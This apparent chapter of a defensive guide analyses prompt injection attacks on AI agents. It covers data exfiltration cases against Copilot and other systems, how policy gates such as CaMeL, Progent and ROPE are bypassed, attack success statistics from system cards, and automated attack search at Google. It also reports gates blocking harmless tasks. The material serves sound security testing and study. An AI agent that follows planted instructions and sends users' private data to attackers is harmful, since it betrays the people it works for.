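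Prompt injection attacks can also exploit conventional software flaws. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes SearchLeak, which combined a prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw. One click could expose a victim's emails, security codes and confidential files. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability. A red team that examined only the model and its filters would have missed the web flaws, and a web security team might have missed the prompt injection.

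The number of end-to-end runs grows quickly. If the office assistant has eight sources of text and five ways to send data out, there are 40 routes to test. With ten ordinary tasks and 25 attempts for each combination, the team needs 10,000 runs. Software can carry these out, and nobody has to judge the assistant's replies, because an attempt counts as a success if the invented figure reaches the testers' server.

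End-to-end runs can still give false reassurance if the first guardrail stops every injection the testers use, because the later guardrails are then never tested. A team that tested Copilot with well-known injections might have seen the detector block them all and concluded that data could not leak. To test the rest of the system, testers should repeat the runs with the detector switched off, as if an attacker had found a way past it. For Copilot, this would have meant letting the planted instructions take effect and then trying every kind of link and image that the display accepted.

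Even that might not have revealed the Teams service. The finders discovered it only after what Ravia calls "tedious digging" through the approved domains. The testers would also have had to check whether any service on those domains would fetch an address from outside the list. This is a component test of the browser rule, but it examines what the approved services can do rather than whether the rule blocks other domains.

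Component tests are also quicker to rerun after a change and make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If an end-to-end run leaks the salary figure, the team can use the logs to see which guardrails the injection reached, then test those separately.

Reddy and Gujral recommend treating each new data source or feature as a new place to attack, testing it before and after release, and turning every failure into a regression test. If the office assistant gained access to the company's chat system, testers would rerun the old injections by placing them in chat messages, even with the same model and detector. They would also check whether the assistant could now leak information from emails into a chat that outsiders can read.

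## Policy gates that restrict actions instead of judging text

A restriction on Gemini's code, rather than a filter, protected it from the data theft that worked on Grok. Policy gates apply the same kind of restriction to an agent's tool calls, and some also check where the data in a call came from.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines two language models with a program interpreter. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a meeting reminder.

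A "privileged" model receives the request but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that gets the last email, extracts Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address. The interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which cannot call tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an email address.

An injection in the email cannot add a step such as forwarding the inbox, because the program is already written. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's developers pointed out this weakness in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. To address it, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an address extracted from an untrusted email is itself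 untrusted. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the address's label. If the address belongs to a known contact, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes but cannot add a branch. If the office assistant's program says to confirm the booking when the restaurant is open and cancel it otherwise, a web page with false opening hours can still cause a cancellation.

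The privileged model has to write code for data it has never seen, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's substantial running time to writing these programs, rewriting them after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used almost three times as many tokens.

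### Progent: rules for tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between it and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives an error message after a blocked call and can try another way to finish the task.

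A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion when it allows anything P did not. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions like this one exactly, makes the comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval by a person or a preset rule. An injection may therefore fool the model that writes the policy, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions without approval.

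Suppose the office manager's assistant runs behind such a gate. The model reads the dinner request and writes a policy that allows searching the mailbox and reading web pages. The policy doesn't yet allow outgoing email, because the request doesn't contain the restaurant's address. The assistant finds the address in the email thread, and the model proposes allowing a message to it. This would expand the policy, so the gate requires the manager's approval. The manager recognises the restaurant and approves.

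The mailbox also contains the stranger's hidden instruction to forward the salary emails. If the assistant tries to obey, the gate blocks the message because no rule allows sending to the stranger's address. If the injection also gets the model to propose such a rule, the manager receives another approval request, for an unfamiliar address, and can refuse it.

The protection has limits even here. A manager who has just approved one address may approve the next without reading it. The rule for the restaurant restricts only the recipient, so if the assistant followed a hidden instruction to paste the salaries into the booking confirmation, the gate would let the message through.

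### DRIFT and ROPE: expected steps and accepted sources

DRIFT, another gate, uses the request to determine which steps the agent should take, then checks the agent's actions against those steps. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own steps and instead restricts the sources of sensitive values.

To set up ROPE, developers list the tools that change something or send data out, and the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a language model that reads only trusted input decides where the value of each listed argument may come from. The usual choices are the user's request, an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the user's own records. When the agent proposes a call, code checks that the exact value appears in an accepted source. If the manager asks the assistant to reply to Anna, the check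 would accept an address from a message that the mail system has verified as Anna's, but not one from a stranger's email signed "Anna".

Ma and colleagues prove that, if the platform's sender labels are truthful, rewording an injection cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts.

### An exact filter for known secrets

Code can also check text reliably when developers know the forbidden text in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). An automated attacker then tried to extract them over as many as 500 rounds of ten attacks, revising its attacks as it went.

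Of nine configurations, only the two with an output filter recorded no leaks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt. With any of the other defences used alone, such as security warnings to the model or a filter on the user's input, the model leaked most or all of the secrets within 300 rounds. The paper reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two filtered configurations, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would add up to 30,000.

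This task suits exact checks because the developer can list every secret, a token is useless unless complete, and a normal reply never needs to contain one. But the study scored leaks by matching text in much the same way as the filter did. A token spelled out letter by letter would have passed the filter without counting as a leak, so the count of zero leaks shows only that the filter caught exact copies. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells such testing, acknowledge this limit.

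The attacks also came from the user rather than from planted content. In the office assistant, a filter like this could protect a password but would protect salaries poorly, because "52,000" can be written as "fifty-two thousand" and the manager sometimes needs to see the figures.

### Attacks on the gates

Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even though the gate approved every policy expansion automatically, and to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The developers excluded two attacks that steer the agent to a different hotel, because Progent does not try to stop misuse of actions the task requires.

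*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The team then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, so that the model maintaining the policy would allow it. This attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

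That is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The team used only one attack template and suspects that the template's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three environments, no attack worked even without a defence.

Some gates were less effective against a stronger attack. Ma and colleagues used the AutoDojo attack on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, attack success against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Against Progent, it exceeded 12% on two of three models. Attack success against ROPE, which had been 0.2–0.3% with the fixed attack, hardly changed, though ROPE's own developers ran the test.

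Damianakis and Psounis (November 2026) tested all three gates in *AUTOPI*, which introduces an automated attack tool. In each of 351 AgentDojo scenarios, they replayed once, unchanged, an injection that had worked on an undefended Qwen3.6-35B. The injections succeeded again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent (about 27), 2.6% with DRIFT (about 9) and 8.3% with ROPE (about 29). The gates also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

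The attack tool never adapted to the gates, so these rates are lower bounds on what it could achieve. They are also a poor basis for ranking the gates, since DRIFT did best in the replay but worst when AutoDojo adapted to it. ROPE's rate in the replay was probably higher because it does not cover some of the attack goals. In its developers' tests with fixed attacks, 44 of the 51 successful attacks came from two of the AgentDojo environments used in the replay.

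### How to red-team a policy

Damianakis and Psounis left CaMeL out of the replay because rewriting an injection cannot test a system that resists injected text by design. A red team tests a gate by searching for harmful actions that the rules allow, rather than for wording that a classifier would miss. It can often do this without a language model, by submitting tool calls directly.

For the office assistant, testers could submit a message with one approved and one unapproved recipient, an address that merely contains an approved one, or a calendar invitation that emails its guests. ROPE handles the first two by checking every item in a list and matching only whole values. But nothing protects a harmful argument that its developers leave off their list. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct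 and complete policies, which people easily get wrong.

Testers should also try sequences of permitted actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL checks each call using only the information available at that moment. The assistant might share an empty document with an outsider, which looks harmless, and later write salary data into it.

The origin labels need separate tests. Most designs treat everything the user types as trusted, so a manager who pastes in a stranger's text gives it the wrong label. A contact list can create a similar problem if the gate trusts all contacts and the assistant can save an address from a stranger's email as one. An attacker can then get an address saved first and have the assistant use it afterward. ROPE therefore requires a check on values before they enter trusted records.

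Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieved the data, and a second put a summary of it into a written request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending data separately from instructions, with its labels attached, stopped this. In a larger test, CaMeL on each agent cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and adding the separate channel reduced it to zero.

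Testers look for unguarded channels, where an agent's actions can have effects without passing through the gate. When Progent runs as a proxy between the agent and its external tools, it cannot intercept calls to tools built into the agent. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, so a gate that checked only tool calls would have missed it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which relies on errors that an attacker can trigger.

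Testing approval prompts requires human participants. Testers can mix requests to approve a stranger's address with ordinary requests and count how many of the strangers' addresses participants approve. They should do this both at the start of a working session and late in it, because CaMeL's developers and Anthropic both warn that users tire of checking what they approve. Shi and colleagues reported zero successful attacks, but they assumed a careful reviewer who would refuse any rule that added a malicious address.

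A fault in the rules is easier to fix than a classifier's blind spot. If the gate accepts a partial match on an address, it does so every time, and one correction stops every injection that relied on the fault, whatever wording the attacker uses.

### Harm that stays within the rules

Many of the remaining attacks break no rule. In 23 of ROPE's 51 failures, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. The harm was in the reply itself, so the gate had no tool call to block. The office assistant could likewise tell the manager that the restaurant has closed. CaMeL explicitly excludes such harm from its goals.

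In another 21 failures, a permitted message contained harmful content. In one, the user asked the agent to summarise an article for a colleague, Alice, and the article contained an instruction to send Alice a phishing link. Alice was an approved recipient, so ROPE allowed the message. A rule forbidding all links would also block useful ones. The dinner booking has the same problem, since a confirmation for the wrong evening goes to the same address as a correct one.

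In the last seven cases, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value from text that an attacker could write. The genuine value and the planted one then had the same origin, so no origin check could tell them apart.

### The dispute over lost usefulness

Gates can also block work when nobody is attacking. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE treats a bill's text as something an attacker could have written, so it blocked the payment. Of 96 harmless tasks that failed after ROPE had blocked a call, 83 failed for similar reasons.

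Critics argue that stricter gates reduce an agent's usefulness too much. On AgentDyn without attacks, an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks. It completed 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Setting up a gate can also take a lot of work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left ROPE out of one comparison because it would have needed a new audited list of sensitive arguments and new source tracking for 349 environments.

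Damianakis and Psounis would rather start by training the model itself. They ran four automated attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 without a gate, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios. For a model that robust, a gate that reduces useful work by 18 points may not seem worth adding.

Willison replies that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that openly accepts the loss. It proposes agents that deliberately cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and calls this "a valuable trade-off". Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares filters to web application firewalls, which are at best a safety net for known attacks. It favours separating privileges to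 limit the damage, but concedes that agents may then succeed less often because they have less context.

The loss may shrink as models improve. On a benchmark where several agents share professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But they switched off CaMeL's rules about data, and a deployment that used those rules would probably lose more.

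Results for the same gate also vary widely. The Progent paper reported little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with the 7B model both writing the policies and doing the tasks, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Developers therefore have to measure the loss with their product's model and tasks.

How well a gate works depends on how specific the user's request is. An assistant that confirms bookings with known restaurants can work under tight rules, but one told to "deal with my inbox" must take instructions from the same text that the gate treats as untrusted. A wrongly blocked action is also easier to fix than a wrongly allowed one. If the gate blocks a booking, the manager can send the message by hand, but nobody can recall a salary list that has gone to a stranger. A developer can reduce wrong blocks by gating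 only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending email.

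## Anthropic's system cards: attack success by product, attempts and safeguards

The value of a strict gate depends on how often injections would succeed without it. Anthropic publishes estimates of attack success for its own models in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. The cards break down these estimates by product, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether safeguards outside the model were on.

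A surface is a type of environment the agent works in. In coding, the agent reads files and command output. In computer use, it looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard, and in browser use it works through web pages. In tool use, it makes structured calls, such as the office assistant's call to send an email. The added safeguards are the probes that scan incoming content for injections and, in some tests, the classifier that checks risky actions. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode".

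The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 from two Anthropic system cards, the one published with the model in July 2026 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, which includes a retest of Opus 5. In every row the model used extended thinking, so it reasoned at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attack attempt succeeded. The safeguards are the full auto mode in the browser rows and the probes alone in the others.

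| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, no safeguards | Successful tries, safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, July | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, September | 200 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
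| Computer use, July | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, September | 200 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, July | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, September | 10 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Without safeguards, the success rate against this one model ranges from 0.18% to 90.93%, depending on the test. Much of the difference comes from the attackers. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. For coding, Gray Swan trains Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the new ones. The browser attacks come from professional red-teamers. According to the September card, these attacks were generated against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied to newer ones, which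 makes the browser test closer to a static test set than to an adaptive attack. The browser test also allows 10 tries, compared with 200 for Shade. Because of these differences, the table can't show that browsing is safer than coding.

Browser results from different cards do not form a trend either, because Anthropic changed the test. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 tries per environment and counted only the attacks that the model saw. By July 2026, it was allowing ten tries and choosing environments in which the model always saw the attack.

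### From one try to a hundred

The best-known figures from these cards concern Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, that ten attempts raised this to 33.6%, and that a hundred raised it to 63%. If every try succeeded independently with the same probability, the formula for repeated attempts would give

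1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%

The reported figure is a little lower at ten tries and much lower at a hundred, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed in the easy ones within the first few tries, and most later tries go into scenarios where attacks rarely or never work.

The figures closely fit a simple model in which 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, each try at one of these succeeds 7.5% of the time, and tries at the other 37% always fail. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one try, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures would fit about as well, including some in which attacks on the harder scenarios succeed after a few thousand tries, so three figures aren't enough to distinguish a safe scenario from one that is very difficult to attack.

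The computer-use results for Opus 5 show the same pattern more directly. In July, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. The attacker succeeded in about one in 13 attempts in that scenario and failed in all 200 in each of the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the 14. A developer whose product resembles the vulnerable scenario should expect a much higher rate, so it helps to know what the scenarios where attacks succeeded had in common, which a table of percentages doesn't show.

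Assuming equal difficulty causes little error when successes are rare and attempts are few. On a later benchmark, one try against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The formula predicts about 3% for 15 tries, and the measured rate was 2.0%. One try against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for 15 tries, and the measured rate was 20.0%.

Anthropic presents the Opus 4.5 test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, as a measure of how susceptible the models themselves are. News reports also left this unclear. The Decoder, for instance, wrote of attacks getting through the model's "safeguards". The benchmark's attacks are meant to extract confidential data, give the agent a competing goal, or make it produce prohibited content such as malicious code or take prohibited actions such as unauthorised payments. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on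 several models from an online arena where thousands of people attack leading models. A hundred tries therefore meant a hundred tries with existing attacks, without an attacker learning about Opus 4.5 along the way. Anthropic warned that determined attackers with time to iterate would probably do better.

The card has two versions of the result. One covers only indirect injections, which are planted in outside data. The other also includes jailbreaks and direct injections, in which the attacker prompts the model directly, and its success rates were higher for every model. The Decoder described its three figures only as prompt injection, so they may come from the combined version. If they do, they overstate the risk from indirect injections, such as those in a stranger's email.

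Anthropic calls its tests with 200 tries deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. But an attacker can spread tries across many targets. Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes. The stranger who wants the salary emails could write to a thousand companies, and each company's security staff would see only one message. These tries would not be independent, because the text is the same each time. If it works on one assistant, it will probably work on many that run the same model.

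### What the safeguards add

VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, with extended thinking, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the February 2026 test also had 14, the safeguards protected three scenarios, a small number on which to base an estimate. In the same kind of test on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate for one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, though, the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them, a difference of one scenario. The safeguards almost certainly did not help the attacker, so a difference that small can be chance.

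The browser test in July had more scenarios and gave a clearer result. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but even without safeguards only about 48 of 1,290 tries did. The effect of auto mode is easier to see with Claude Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of tries and broke 81 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode, one try succeeded. Anthropic notes that its Claude Cowork product always runs the probes, so the figures without safeguards don't apply to Cowork's users. They are more relevant to a company that builds its own browser agent on the model and has no comparable checks.

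The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, that result rules out attackers succeeding in more than about 2.3% of similar scenarios with ten tries at each. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who revise their attacks against auto mode. The browser attacks had been developed against an older model, and the twelve-defence study repeatedly found that attacks prepared for a different target understate what an adaptive attacker can do.

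In September, the stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, produced a less reassuring result for coding. The probes cut successful tries against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 tries. If the scenarios were equally difficult, an attacker would need five or six tries on average with the probes and about one without. The probes only delay the attacker unless someone is watching for the extra tries.

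The probes also helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger attacker, they stopped about 80% of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 5 but only 19% of those that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, lowering the success rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 15.76%. Sonnet 5 resisted far more attacks without the probes, and the attacks that succeeded against it may have looked less like injections and so been harder for the probes to detect. The models may also respond differently when a probe flags something.

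If the first explanation is right, a developer can't multiply the failure rates of two layers to get the failure rate of both. Anthropic describes the layers in auto mode as failing independently, because the probes read incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Placing checks at different points probably reduces how often both layers miss the same attack. But the text the probe reads also influences what the agent later does, and a clever pretext could make the text look routine and the action look justified. Anthropic reports only the combined result for the browser, so the cards don't show how often both layers still miss the same attack.

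The injection results also include no false-positive rate for the probes or for auto mode. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode gave one for the action classifier, but comparing attacks stopped with legitimate work interrupted requires combining tests run at different times on different traffic.

### A misuse filter that exposed a weaker model

In September, Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep its misuse classifiers on. These classifiers route suspected hacking or biology requests to an older model, so the injection tests measured for the first time what happens when that model takes over mid-task.

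In the coding tests, the cybersecurity classifier often wrongly flagged the work, the planted attack or both as hacking, and Opus 4.8, an older model that is much easier to hijack, answered instead of Fable 5.1. With the original Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 served about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. Since the overall success rate was 56.87%, nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must have worked.

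The zeros may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance because the two groups of requests differed. The misuse classifier had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have carried the most effective injections. This test can't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted those too. A direct comparison would require sending the same requests to Fable 5.1 with the classifier off.

The fallback probably also explains why Opus 5 did worse against the original coding attacker in September than in July. The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, but Opus 4.8 served 57% of the requests to Opus 5 in the September retest.

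Browser sessions fell back to an older model in 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards. Gray Swan's separate benchmark showed no such effect, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs on the fallback model and four in 5,471 on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. It would have missed the problem if it had kept testing the misuse filter and the injection defences separately. An assistant that switches models when a filter fires or the main model is overloaded needs injection tests that force the switch.

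### The Gray Swan competition and its benchmark

The Shade and browser tests cover only Claude models. To compare Claude with other companies' models, Anthropic uses a benchmark drawn from Gray Swan's public competitions. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one of these, the contest in which attackers succeeded against all 13 leading models.

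Participants wrote injections meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files, compromise a system or send money. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It removed duplicate attacks and kept those that transferred well to models other than the one they were written for. The version in the July card had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. For each model, Gray Swan estimates the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1, 10 and 15 tries.

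In July, the attack success rate within 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best-scoring model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where even a single try succeeded more often than 15 tries against Opus 5.

These comparisons are inexact because the July benchmark ran Claude models without added safeguards but ran other companies' models through their public services, which may include their own filters. Any such filters would have favoured the competitors, so Claude's lead could be larger if all the models were tested without safeguards. But the test is of little use to customers comparing finished products, because it leaves out Claude's added safeguards and doesn't establish which safeguards the other models had.

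Models that were targeted in the contest also tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models released later, because people tailor their attacks to the models they are given. Anthropic warned in July that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were not comparable for this reason. From September it left every model that the contests had targeted out of the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models are all tested with attacks written for other models.

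Gray Swan also did not test Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the computer-use scenarios. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in these scenarios, where attacks had a 4.1% success rate in 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. If Qwen has the same weakness, its overall attack success rate would have been higher with computer use included.

The choice of attacks also has a large effect on the measured success rate. In September, Gray Swan added results from newer competitions, which brought the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the switch to runs with fallbacks may have contributed. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%. In July, the best rival model's rate had been eight times that of Opus 5. Less than six weeks later, with new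 attacks and a different set of rival models, it was less than twice as high. Claude models had the lowest rates on both versions, and most of the rival models in September were between 24% and 53%, so the general ranking is better supported than any particular ratio.

### When a test stops finding failures

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to perfect to be distinguished. Anthropic introduced the new benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score on the old one for several releases. A near-zero attack success rate on a saturated benchmark might mean that the model resists almost any injection, or that it is just good enough to resist the particular attacks in the test.

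In November 2025, Shade's computer-use attacks failed against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in every scenario, even after 200 tries and without safeguards. Anthropic took this as a sign that the test had become too easy and said it would develop stronger attacks. In the next Opus card, published in February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 tries. The newer model may have been weaker in some ways, but better attacks probably account for much of the increase.

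Saturation can also hide how the models rank. In the September retest with the original coding attacker, Opus 5 was the second most robust of four models, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding against it, compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1 and 9.70% for Fable 5. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 was the least robust. Sonnet 5 was the most robust both times, but Fable 5.1 overtook it with the probes on. A developer who chose Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 for a coding agent because of the first test would have picked the model that was less robust against a more capable attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker far more permissive than a realistic threat, but will use it as the main coding test from now on.

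Different tests can rank the same models differently even when neither test is saturated. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 2.6% of cases against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. In the browser without safeguards, they succeeded in 29.7% of tries against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The browser result matters more for an assistant that mostly reads web pages, so anyone choosing a model for that use from the Gray Swan figure alone would have chosen the wrong one.

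Mistakes in the test setup are harder to notice when all the attack success rates are low. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs because a changed default setting had left thinking on in tests meant to measure the newest models without it. In July, the system card had reported a success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking, with one scenario broken. The corrected test found a rate of 3.57%, with four scenarios broken. A customer who had turned thinking off would have relied on a figure about nine times too low. The Opus 4.6 card opens with a list of changes made after release, so a developer who copies a figure into a safety case should record which version of the card it came from.

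None of the main injection figures for Opus 5 came from people attacking the finished model in the open. Earlier cards had included results from such attacks, made during a live bug bounty. In July, when customers were already using Opus 5, Anthropic was still setting up its bounty and promised to add the results later.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the September card. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the new model's card. A developer who upgrades the office assistant to a new model can't carry over the old attack success rates, even if every guardrail stays the same. The developer would need to rerun the injection tests with the assistant's own mailbox, tools and policy gate before the new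 model goes into production.

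## Automated red teams at Google and OpenAI

Every new model needs to be tested again for injection, and people cannot write attacks fast enough. Google DeepMind's researchers found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but new versions kept arriving, and the same attack could succeed in one run and fail in the next, so they built programs to write the attacks. OpenAI did the same, and by 2026 it had trained a model specifically for this work. Both companies also train their products' models on the attacks these programs find, so a low attack success rate may show only that a model has learned to resist the kinds of attacks these programs write.

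### The test scenario for Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario similar to the office assistant's mailbox. In an invented conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and now asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The attacker wrote that email to make Gemini send the private detail to an outside address. In another version, the attacker plants text in a calendar invitation to make Gemini copy the secret into the shared event. An attempt counts as a success only if Gemini makes a working tool call that contains the correct secret.

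Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* points out that this is harder than getting a model to write something forbidden, because the attacker has not seen the conversation. One text has to extract whatever secret is there. If A_i(x) is 1 when text x succeeds in conversation i and 0 when it fails, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

(A_1(x) + … + A_N(x)) / N

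over N practice conversations. The team then tried the best texts on 500 conversations that the search had not used. The attack success rate here is therefore the share of conversations in which a single text works, whereas the search attacker in the twelve-defence study could write a new text for every scenario. The Gemini measure suits a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of people.

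A result of 0 or 1 gives a search little guidance, so three of the team's attacks measure how close each text came to triggering the harmful call. In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes texts, Gemini's output probabilities provide the measure, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam search uses the same probabilities but adds random fragments to a blunt request and keeps those that help, so its texts end in gibberish. TAP uses only Gemini's output and counts how many edits would turn it into the desired call. A fourth program rewrites successful texts into thousands of variants, mainly for use as training data.

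For every combination of secret, format and tool, at least one of the three search attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a text that worked in more than 70% of the unseen conversations. A highly successful text could cost less than $10 to produce. Password reset tokens were harder to steal than passport numbers, probably because they are much longer and Gemini had to copy them exactly.

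### Eight added defences

The team then added eight defences, one at a time, and tested each against attacks that tried to steal a passport number through the calendar. Four of the defences changed the prompt by giving Gemini examples of injections, marking the untrusted text (the Spotlighting method), paraphrasing that text, or following it with a warning not to reveal private information.

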